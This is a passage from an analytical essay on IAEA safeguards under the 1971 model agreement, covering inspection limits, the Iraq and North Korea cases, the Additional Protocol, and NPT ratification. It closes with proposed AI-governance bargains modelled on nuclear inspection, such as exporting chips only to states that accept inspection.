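Military work was also closed to inspectors. If a state takes uranium out of inspection to fuel a submarine, paragraph 14 requires it to keep the IAEA informed of the uranium's total quantity and composition. The IAEA has to agree to the timing and the reporting arrangements, but it neither approves the military activity nor learns classified details about it.

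### Where inspectors could go

Paragraph 76(c) gives inspectors on a routine inspection access "only to the strategic points" and to the plant's accounting and operating records. Paragraph 116 defines strategic points as places that together give inspectors the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. West Germany had pressed for this principle since 1967.

Two of the negotiators explained the new rule differently. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the IAEA would select the points, whereas Ungerer wrote in the same collection that the IAEA and the state would define them jointly. The text partly supports both accounts. The IAEA selects the points when it studies the plant's design, but they take effect through "subsidiary arrangements", detailed documents that require the state's agreement. A government that wants to keep inspectors out of part of a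 plant can therefore argue its case when these arrangements are negotiated.

Inspectors have the widest access at the beginning. A state first sends the IAEA a report of all its nuclear material. Until the state and the IAEA agree on the strategic points, inspectors may go anywhere that the report or their own inspections indicate material is present. After that, their routine access is limited to those points.

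If routine inspections did not give the IAEA enough information, paragraph 73 allowed it to make a "special inspection", which could extend beyond the strategic points. Paragraph 77 required the state's agreement to the extra access. If the state refused, the dispute could go to the IAEA's board or to arbitration, and the board could demand immediate action if it found this "essential and urgent". The IAEA therefore needed either the government's consent or a political decision in Vienna to look beyond the strategic points.

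### Who kept the accounts

Paragraph 7 requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA verifies the findings of that system, and paragraph 31 requires it to make full use of the state's work and avoid unnecessary duplication. A country with a better national system should therefore receive less inspection. Euratom's members and Japan both based their later agreements with the IAEA on this principle.

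Kratzer explained the arrangement by saying that the IAEA would have needed far more staff and intruded further into the plants if it had kept the accounts itself. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another contributor to the collection, thought inspection should make governments give up any idea of diversion, and did not want it to become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

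A company's auditor can usually count on the owners wanting to catch a dishonest employee, but IAEA inspectors must consider that the state itself may be diverting plutonium, and the state controls both the plant and the national accounts of nuclear material. Paragraph 7 therefore includes "independent measurements and observations" in the IAEA's verification. Inspectors can take duplicate samples, check the calibration of instruments and use their own equipment. Kratzer considered this right essential because a finding that nobody had diverted material had to rest on evidence that did not come from the inspected party.

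The committee also considered how much responsibility the IAEA should bear. The agency's staff had drafted a clause under which the IAEA would apply safeguards to prevent diversion. Australia objected that only a state could prevent diversion, and the final text refers only to verifying that diversion has not happened.

### How long they could stay

Paragraphs 79 and 80 limit the time that inspectors can spend on routine visits. The limits depend on the kind of plant and on how much nuclear material it holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. To compare different materials, the IAEA uses a unit called the effective kilogram. Paragraph 104 defines it as follows:

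- For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms.
- For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment.
- For uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.0001.
- For uranium at or below 0.5%, and for thorium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% counts as 0.93², or about 0.86 effective kilograms. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 3% counts as 0.0009, so a tonne of it counts about as much as one kilogram of bomb-grade uranium.

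Squaring the enrichment makes reactor fuel look quite harmless. In Holdren's example, 19.7 kilograms of 5% fuel yield a kilogram of bomb-grade uranium. The fuel counts as about 0.05 effective kilograms, roughly 6% of what the bomb-grade kilogram would count for. Such a low count was reasonable when very few countries could enrich uranium, but it understates the risk from fuel in a country with its own enrichment plant.

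A plant with no more than five effective kilograms can receive only one routine inspection a year. For larger plants, paragraph 80 sets the ceilings below, where E is the number of effective kilograms. A "man-year" is 300 inspector-days, and an inspector-day is up to eight hours of access by one person.

| Kind of plant | Ceiling on routine inspection, in inspector-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 (one-sixth of a man-year) |
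| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is greater |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

For a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, the ceiling is 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days, or two man-years. At eight hours a day, this comes to 4,800 hours, enough for one inspector to be present around the clock for 200 days. Kratzer expected the formula to permit "continuous access" to commercial plants of this kind, but at a plant this size it does so only if the plant is idle for part of the year or the night shift goes uninspected.

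The square root favours large plants. A plant handling 1,600 kilograms of plutonium would have a ceiling of 1,200 inspector-days, only twice that of a plant handling 400 kilograms. This makes some sense because a plant four times as large does not need four times as many measuring points. But the larger plant gets less inspection per kilogram, and its accounts are more uncertain because measurement errors tend to grow with the amount of material.

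The ceiling for a power reactor of any size is one-sixth of 300 inspector-days, or 50 a year. This is generous, since the Yankee reactor inspection that Foster had described to the West Germans took only four inspector-days.

The fuel plants that worried German industry fell in between. A plant that processed 500 tonnes of 3% uranium a year handled 450 effective kilograms, so the rules capped inspection at 100 + 0.4 × 450 = 280 inspector-days a year. An inspector could be there on most working days, so the German firms were protected mainly by the limit on where inspectors could go.

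Inspectors can pool the allowances that the formulas set for all plants of one kind in a country and use more of the total at a plant that concerns them, although the state may complain of "undue concentration". Special inspections do not count toward the ceilings. However, paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, so it is not entitled to use the full allowance.

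Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice before visiting a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for most other plants. The IAEA may make some visits without notice, but whenever practicable it must tell the state the general periods in which to expect them. Imai suspected that the paragraphs on inspection frequency would have been different if the committee had had more time. He also admitted that delegates had not always understood the agreed text in the same way.

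### How much could go missing

Paragraph 28 defines the aim of inspection as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The committee did not define "timely" or "significant".

Later in the 1970s, with the help of an advisory group, the IAEA set a significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aimed to detect missing material within about a month if the material was ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if it was low-enriched uranium. Both numbers for plutonium are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms, and the IAEA has estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Detection after a month could come too late to stop the first bomb, but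 the prospect of detection might still deter a government that expected a response.

Measurement error also limits what inspectors can detect. Paragraph 30 requires them to report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The 1 to 2% uncertainty that Ramisch had cited would come to 4 to 8 kilograms a year in the plant handling 400 kilograms of plutonium. At the upper end, a significant quantity could disappear within the expected error. More inspector-days would help catch false records but would not make the plant's scales and samples much more accurate.

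### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The committee designed the rules to catch a state that took material from its declared plants. Italy's representative told the committee he could not conceive of the IAEA having to deal with material that a party had not declared. The members also declined to let inspectors use information about nuclear material from any source whatever. Australia warned that a hostile neighbour might supply false information and set off something like a police investigation. American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency need not search for secret plants, because the United States would provide information when necessary.

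Some officials already knew these convenient assumptions were weak. In Washington in 1967, Philip Farley had made the point about undeclared plants. Doubts grew after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. People asked whether inspectors would have noticed misuse of the reactor in time for anyone to act, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). By 1984 the American government had a detailed review of how the committee had negotiated the rules, but it kept the review confidential until 1996.

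Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors regularly checked its declared research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and in late 1990 they found the declared highly enriched uranium in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings on the same site. It was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method that most specialists considered obsolete, and was also developing centrifuges. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them access to the whole country, but they still needed help from foreign intelligence and a defector.

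The 1971 rules do not entirely explain this failure. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, including material the state does not report. The IAEA could also have asked for a special inspection, but it needed some reason to suspect a particular place. Inspectors were unlikely to find such a reason because they saw only strategic points and national records. Governments had chosen a system that did not disturb their industries, but routine inspections under it could miss a secret programme.

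### What they found in North Korea

The IAEA did better the following year, without new rules. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) traces how inspectors exposed North Korea. The country had joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its agreement with the IAEA until 1992, long after the eighteen-month deadline. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

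Inspectors visited North Korea six times between May 1992 and February 1993, and took samples from the sealed cabinets in which workers handled plutonium. The samples contained americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. Slightly less than 5% of the plutonium-241 decays each year, which is enough for a good laboratory to distinguish separations done in different years. The results showed that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that it might have 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

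American satellite images had meanwhile revealed two camouflaged waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused to let inspectors see them, then refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection. In April 1993 the board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. A breach of a safeguards agreement is also a breach of the treaty, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out, so the finding gave other governments legal grounds to respond.

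Peh and Park conclude that the system worked, because the IAEA's job is to detect violations and other bodies must enforce the rules. Their argument is persuasive for the period up to 1993. Inspectors caught a false declaration using methods the 1971 rules allowed, but they depended on North Korea letting them into the sites. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and the IAEA monitored only the frozen sites. The agency did not detect the secret uranium enrichment programme that surfaced in 2002.

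### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA looked for ways to find undeclared plants. It could take some measures under the existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. Germany was largely isolated in the negotiations and could no longer withhold ratification of the treaty.

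The protocol requires a state to declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research even if it uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter any place on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. These rules would have covered the buildings next to Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, although a government prepared to hide a weapons programme might have refused the protocol.

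The new access revived worries about secrets, so the protocol provides for "managed access". A state may ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security requirements. It might cover a piece of equipment, switch off a computer screen or choose the inspectors' route through a building. These arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Under the 1971 rules, a state could keep inspectors away from a sensitive process by leaving it off the list of strategic points, whereas under managed access it has to let them in but may shield the details it wants to protect.

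More than 140 states now have an additional protocol in force. Japan, which in 1970 had wanted to abolish unannounced inspections, brought its protocol into force in December 1999, and the Euratom countries followed in 2004. By then both had been under IAEA inspection for more than 20 years, and the industrial espionage that German firms had feared had not become a serious problem.

A state can refuse duties beyond the 1971 model because the NPT requires only a safeguards agreement, which that model already provides. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has said since 2008 that it will not accept further restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. In 2004 it put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors, and the IAEA eventually settled for a partial view of them. Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel remains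 outside the treaty. Both countries complain about unequal treatment, as many non-nuclear states did in 1967, but Brazil's conduct at Resende suggests that it is also protecting its technology.

### Who detected the other violations

Peh and Park acknowledge that inspectors have not always been the first to discover secret nuclear activity. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, which the IAEA later confirmed. In 2003, after negotiations with the United States and Britain, Libya disclosed and gave up a weapons programme that the IAEA had not found.

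Egypt and Syria are cited as examples of detection by the IAEA's own means. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, an Egyptian research centre. Egypt suggested that contaminated transport containers had brought them in, so this was not clearly a violation. In 2008 environmental samples from Dair Alzour, a site where Syria had declared no nuclear activity, contained processed uranium.

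The Syrian case is a doubtful example of independent detection. Israel had bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States had published intelligence identifying it as a reactor before the inspectors arrived. Their samples supported other governments' suspicion. Still, the evidence came from an international body rather than from Syria's enemies, and in 2011 the IAEA's board used its findings to declare Syria in non-compliance. Syria had no additional protocol in force, and after one visit in June 2008 it refused to let the inspectors return.

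## Why did the non-nuclear states accept?

Ratifying the treaty meant accepting both inspection and the ban on nuclear weapons, but governments did not always want both. Early in 1975 Italy tried to get the inspection without the ban. Its fuel suppliers required the IAEA safeguards that Euratom's members had agreed to in 1973, but that agreement would last only while its members were parties to the treaty. Italy therefore sought a waiver, according to *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), a study based largely on American diplomatic papers. The Americans and Europeans would not agree, and Italy heard that ratifying would solve the whole problem.

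A government's reasons for giving up nuclear weapons may not be its reasons for accepting inspection. Italy, West Germany and Japan tolerated inspection mainly because they were already subject to most of it, because it was a condition of the fuel they bought, and because they had negotiated tolerable terms by the end of 1973. American protection and the right to withdraw made it easier to give up nuclear weapons but did little to make inspection more acceptable.

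### What the treaty promised

Diplomats often describe the treaty as a grand bargain, in which the non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV and disarmament under Article VI. If this is right, their willingness to join should have depended on how well the nuclear powers kept those promises.

Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, review archival research that casts doubt on this account. Dane Swango, one of the historians they discuss, argues that the United States conceded little in Article IV because it kept deciding whom to help according to its wider interests, as it had before the treaty. This fits the negotiation of the article, which reassured the industrial states more than it compensated them.

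The disarmament promise probably had even less influence on who joined. It sets no date and the nuclear powers have not disarmed, yet no member has left in protest. At the first review conference, in May 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of progress, but West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified that month. Romania was already a member that September, when its vice-premier, Ilie Verdet, told his Chinese counterpart that many treaties had remained "just blank pieces of paper". *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) finds only thin evidence linking steps towards disarmament to particular successes in stopping the spread of weapons.

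Article VI was still useful to governments that wanted to ratify. In its January 1975 memorandum, the Japanese Foreign Ministry listed the American-Soviet agreements on strategic arms as progress since Japan had signed. But it singled out equality in peaceful nuclear energy as particularly important among the concerns Japan had raised on signing.

Article X, which lets a state leave on three months' notice, made the ban on weapons less final. Brandt and the Japanese ministry both pointed this out to critics at home. But India, Pakistan and Israel would have had the same right if they had joined, and they stayed out, so it cannot explain which states joined. The right was also less useful to a government that disliked inspection, because leaving the treaty might not end inspections. Japan's agreement with the IAEA only suspended the safeguards attached to its American, British and Canadian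 supplies, so those inspections would presumably resume if Japan left.

### Rivals and competitors

An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that countries restrain themselves because they feel safer with the non-proliferation system than without it. If so, we would expect rivals to have joined at about the same time, and a state to have stayed out for as long as its rival did.

There is some evidence that states were more willing to join if their neighbours did. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop a bomb "rather quickly and quite easily", but that its decision would depend on West Germany. The political scientist Daniel Verdier gives this example in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008). He also found that countries ratified somewhat sooner if their neighbours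 had done so, though the effect was only weakly significant. Egypt fits less well, because it joined although Israel did not.

A promise not to build a bomb reassures a neighbour more if someone checks it. Poland and Czechoslovakia made this connection in 1966, when they offered to accept inspection if West Germany did. West Germany and Japan, though, were most concerned about commercial rivals. The five Euratom states ratified on the same day, and Japan waited until they had ratified and it had been promised equal terms.

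### Little left to inspect

The countries that already had the most inspection were among the last to ratify, which is hard to explain if states accepted inspection because it added little to what they had. Japan, which had almost all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, ratified only in 1976, and the Euratom countries, which had their own comprehensive system, only in 1975. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly, but they had hardly anything to inspect.

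A weaker version of the explanation holds. These governments had little to gain by refusing, since the inspectors they already had would stay, but this did not make them hurry. They had only the terms left to argue about, which took several years.

But the terms do not explain all the delay. Italy, like Japan, took at least two more years to ratify after its terms were settled in 1973. During this time, the countries that supplied their fuel became much less patient.

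### India's test and the fuel suppliers

In 1969 President Nixon told his officials that there was to be "no arm twisting" of other states over the treaty. India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and five days later the administration ordered a review of this policy. O'Mahoney argues that the test led the United States and Canada to start pressing states that had signed the treaty to ratify it.

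In August 1974 Fred Ikle, the director of ACDA, and Winston Lord of the State Department proposed a new strategy to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Kissinger doubted that American action could make any country ratify. Ikle replied that Japan and Italy were close to a decision, and that the United States might persuade them to ratify by making nuclear supplies depend on membership.

At first the test had made ratification less likely. Opponents in the Italian foreign ministry used it as a reason for delay, and the Japanese prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said that ratification was under serious reconsideration. The United States had also weakened its case by offering reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was then a party to the treaty. Japanese opponents pointed out that a country evidently did not have to join to get American fuel.

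Canada was blunter than the United States. India's test especially embarrassed the Canadians, who had supplied nuclear exports to India, and in December 1974 they announced much stricter export rules. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, Italy asked for uranium. The Canadians promised only to seriously consider the request after Italy had ratified both the treaty and its safeguards agreement. Italy also wanted American credit for four nuclear power stations, which it needed more urgently after the oil crisis, and Ikle had warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might cause trouble. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April. The prime minister, Aldo Moro, told his ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

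South Korea offers the clearest sequence of events:

- On 19 December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor.
- On 6 January 1975 the Canadian foreign minister put the condition in a letter to Seoul.
- By 26 February a Canadian diplomat had confidential word that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify.
- On 7 March an American senator proposed holding up a loan for another South Korean reactor.
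- On 23 April South Korea ratified.

By this account, Park had decided that South Korea would ratify the treaty before the American loan threat, which many scholars credit for the decision. Before January, South Korean diplomats at the IAEA had responded to any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare". Park's secret nuclear weapons programme continued after ratification, until December 1976.

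The evidence for Japan is less conclusive. American officials repeatedly told the Japanese in 1975 that ratification would make nuclear trade easier, and by early 1976 Japanese industry was convinced that future supplies depended on it. But Japan was already negotiating its inspection terms, and its nuclear industry wanted to join anyway. O'Mahoney accepts that outside pressure was not the only consideration. He also shows that this pressure cannot explain why West Germany and the Netherlands accepted the treaty, because both parliaments had approved it before India's test.

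Other researchers have found little connection between the treaty and nuclear supplies. Swango concluded that the United States was unwilling to use fuel as leverage, and Matthew Fuhrmann found that treaty members were on average no more likely than other states to receive nuclear technology. O'Mahoney replies that a successful threat does not show up in such data, because the buyer ratifies and the supplier never has to cut it off. One could use this argument to excuse a lack of evidence for almost any threat, but the documents record these threats and, in Italy's case, the prime minister's response.

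Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Since 1971, the American contracts had allowed Washington to suspend deliveries that conflicted with its duties under the treaty. In its memorandum, the Japanese ministry concluded that Japan should join to secure its supply. But Article III only obliges a supplier to require safeguards on what it sells, and Japan's imports already had them, so Japan could legally have kept buying fuel without joining.

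Fuel dependence easily explains why non-nuclear states accepted inspection of imported material, since imported fuel had come with inspections since the 1950s. To get them to accept inspection of their other nuclear material, the suppliers had to threaten to go beyond what the treaty required of suppliers.

### Protection from allies

Countries under American or Soviet protection had less need of a bomb, which helps explain why West Germany and Japan could consider a permanent ban at all. An article on Bunk, a history website, describes this protection as a trade in which a country had to forgo nuclear ambitions, but that is too simple because Britain and France belonged to NATO and had nuclear weapons.

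The treaty itself contains no such protection. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declared that they would assist any member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, in accordance with the United Nations Charter. The non-nuclear states had asked for more. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the making of the treaty, attributes American reluctance to promise more partly to the Vietnam War.

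American protection cannot explain the timing, because West Germany and Japan had it the whole time they were holding out. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes more than seven decades of American efforts to keep allies and adversaries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the United States did not always want its allies to join the treaty. In January 1972 Nixon told the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned". He then asked Sato to forget the remark. Nixon apparently wanted China to worry about a Japanese bomb, and Kissinger privately confirmed the policy to Sato in 1973.

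Word of this spread in Tokyo. In September 1974 a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that opponents of the treaty in the ruling party relied largely on the claim that Washington did not want Japan to ratify. He thought even a low-key remark from President Ford would be crucial. Ford and Kissinger then gave several assurances that they wanted Japan to ratify, and Prime Minister Takeo Miki promised Ford that he would proceed. American pressure on Japan in 1975 was therefore partly an effort to undo the effect of earlier American advice.

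Alliances affected states' acceptance of inspection only indirectly. A country protected by an ally loses less by proving that it has no bomb, but a promise to defend West Germany did not address a fuel company's concern that inspectors might learn its trade secrets.

### Verdier's model

Verdier combines several of these explanations by treating the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else.

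Each country in his model has one local rival. If neither builds a bomb, both score 0. If both do, each scores −c, where c is the cost of the weapons. If only one does, it scores z − c and its rival scores −z, so z measures how intense the rivalry is. When z is greater than c, each country does better by building a bomb whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither did.

The nuclear powers can offer a reward a for joining, a penalty d for staying out and a penalty s for joining and then cheating. Inspectors fail to catch a cheat with probability q. The offer works under two conditions:

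- A country joins if a + d ≥ z − c. The reward and the penalty for staying out must together match what it would gain from a bomb.
- It keeps its promise if a + s ≥ (z − c) ÷ (1 − q). The reward and the penalty for cheating must together match that gain after allowing for the chance of escaping detection.

If z − c is 10 and inspectors miss half the cheats, the reward for complying and the penalty for cheating must add up to at least 20. If inspectors miss nine in ten, the total must be at least 100. Good inspection therefore lets the nuclear powers enforce the treaty with much smaller rewards and penalties. But the model assumes that inspection places no burden on an honest country, so it cannot explain why West Germany and Japan argued about inspection for years.

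A single treaty is easier to negotiate than many separate deals, but it gives every country the same reward, including those that would have joined for less. Separate deals can give each country only what it requires to join. Verdier shows that the nuclear powers may do best by combining the two. Countries with weak rivalries get only the treaty, while those with stronger rivalries also get a security guarantee or some other individual incentive. If a country demands more than its restraint is worth to the nuclear powers, they leave it out and punish it.

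Verdier tested this on the dates when countries ratified, with up to 157 countries in the sample. A country in a long-running military rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41% lower than a similar country without one. A superpower's guarantee raised the rate by 71%. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. The rate from 1977 to 1991 was half that of the years before and after, which he attributes to a split among the nuclear suppliers and to weak inspection. His explanation fits the evidence that supplies mattered, although the end of the Cold War may also explain the rise after 1991.

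The result for guarantees is less solid than it looks. It appears only when Verdier separates out the Rio Pact, the American alliance with Latin America, whose members ratified at a 57% lower rate. He has no ready explanation for the lower rate, though the region's own 1967 treaty may have made the NPT seem less necessary. Many of the guarantees also predated the NPT, so the correlation does not show that countries received protection in return for ratifying. Verdier writes that, with few exceptions, the European members of the two alliances were ready to ratify when the treaty was offered. The exceptions included all five non-nuclear members of Euratom, which had much of the industry the IAEA most needed to inspect.

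Ratification is also a poor measure of whether a state accepted inspection. Many of the countries in the sample had nothing to inspect, and North Korea joined in 1985 but had no inspection agreement until 1992.

Verdier also tested whether countries joined because others had. Some scholars explain nuclear restraint by norms, and would expect pressure on the remaining states to grow as more countries joined. Verdier found no such effect, but the number of members is a crude measure of a norm. Sato told Nixon that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons, a feeling that did not depend on how many countries had ratified the treaty. The Japanese ministry also feared that staying out would hurt the country's image. A norm in favour of admitting inspectors is harder to find, because governments mostly treated inspection as a burden that everyone should share.

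### Collusion between the superpowers

The formal model in Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) gives more weight to relations between Washington and Moscow. In the model, most states join willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them together, because either superpower would be worse off if it restrained its allies while the other armed its own. They can sustain this only if few states need coercing.

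On this account, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. They changed their minds after France became a difficult ally for the United States and China became one for the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

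*The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) gives an example of such cooperation. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test in the South African desert and told the United States, which pressed South Africa to stop.

Reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) praised the work but raised several objections. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change. He thinks Moscow's main concern was always West Germany, and that Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. The Soviet position on Article III supports Nuti on this point. Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the theory explains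 earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the IAEA and the 1963 test ban.

Nuti also complains that the model has trouble explaining cases in which a superpower ignored proliferation. Moscow, for example, did not criticise India's 1974 test. O'Mahoney's evidence adds to this difficulty. Nixon encouraged Japan to delay joining, when the model implies he should have pressed it to join, and it was Canada, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, that got South Korea to ratify.

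The model's main weakness in explaining inspection is that it divides states into those that join willingly and those that need coercing. West Germany and Japan fit neither description well, since they used their delay to change the terms and then faced pressure to ratify. *Into the bargain* allows for this better because it treats superpower cooperation as necessary but not sufficient, and argues that the non-nuclear states wrote their own preferences into the treaty.

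Julia Macdonald wonders whether the theory still works without two dominant superpowers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that Russia and China now obstruct measures against Iran and North Korea that they once supported, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### The states that refused

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Brazil and Argentina stayed out until the 1990s. Verdier's model predicts that the nuclear powers will punish such states, but the punishment was often mild. President Carter exempted India from sanctions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and it did not cut off military aid until 1990. When the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it settled for asking these states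 not to test the weapons or openly declare that they had them.

India made nuclear disarmament its condition for joining. Verdier argues that the superpowers could not meet it, because cutting their arsenals would have weakened the guarantees that kept their allies from building bombs. If he is right, Article VI conflicted with one of the main reasons protected states had for joining. Pakistan's refusal fits the argument about reassurance, since joining without India would have meant giving up the bomb while India remained free to build one.

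Israel also objected to inspection itself. After Congress criticised the offer of reactors to Egypt and Israel, the United States said that any buyer would have to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, although neither country would have to join the treaty. Israel backed away from the deal. O'Mahoney suggests that it did not want inspectors at Dimona, the reactor it used in making nuclear weapons.

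Brazil and Argentina accepted full inspection several years before they joined the treaty. Both had rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and each worried about the other's nuclear programme. During the 1980s they began to build trust by cooperating directly on nuclear energy. In 1991 they created a joint agency to inspect each other's plants and signed an agreement that also opened all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

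## What similar bargains have been proposed for AI?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several agreements under which states would accept inspection or limits on their AI work in return for AI chips (specialised processors for training and running advanced models), money or trained models. None of these proposals has become a treaty. They differ most on whether inspectors should visit the United States and China, which lead in AI, or only the countries seeking these benefits from them.

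The comparison with nuclear inspection spread in the spring of 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

### Help with conditions attached

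Klein and Patrick proposed an early version of the exchange in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe two ways to spread AI to poorer countries. One copies Gavi, an alliance that helps such countries buy vaccines and run their own programmes. Under the other, based on Article IV of the NPT, countries would receive models, computing power or finance if they met safety standards and refrained from certain kinds of development and use. Klein and Patrick expect governments to settle somewhere between the two.

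Only the recipients would have to meet these conditions. Klein and Patrick don't specify what the checks would cover, but they expect them to be weaker than nuclear safeguards because nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI does. A state that refused would go without the help or might turn to China, which usually attaches fewer conditions to its aid.

They say the NPT did not have this problem because the superpowers cooperated and buyers had no other supplier. This is only partly right, since rival suppliers undercut one another on safeguards in the 1950s and did not agree on a common rule until the NPT. Competition between the United States and China is a serious obstacle to conditional access, but the nuclear suppliers had to overcome a similar obstacle.

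### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and monitor companies and data centres. The reward would be access to the most advanced AI chips, which members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export in large quantities only to states that the agency had found compliant.

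The agency would check how companies train their largest models. Regulators usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps it takes. Several governments had chosen about 10²⁶ FLOP as the level for extra scrutiny. A company training a model above that level would have to notify its government in advance, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it.

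Monitoring would begin remotely. An auditor might send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could later visit the largest data centres, but to protect trade secrets, Belfield suggests letting them examine only a random selection of chips or racks for tampering. West Germany sought a similar limit in 1967, when it demanded that inspections be confined to strategic points.

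The agreement would also require knowing where the chips were. Belfield proposes a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, and chips that can be located by how long they take to answer a signal. He writes that a chip smuggled from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. That must be a slip, because light takes more than three milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. The true delay would be thousands of times longer, which makes the method easier to use than he implies.

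A state that refused inspection would lose access to new chips until it complied. Belfield thinks this would be a strong incentive because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stay competitive by stockpiling them. Reactor fuel gave suppliers similar leverage over West Germany and Japan, whose reactors needed new fuel every year. Chip supply is also more concentrated, since many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

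In principle, the agency would inspect American companies too. But the threat of losing chips would put little pressure on the United States, which designs many of them and whose allies make the rest of what the industry needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan could perhaps cut off American firms, but that is hard to imagine. The United States would need other reasons to accept inspection, and Belfield points to a shared concern about dangerous models and a wish not to be undercut by less careful countries.

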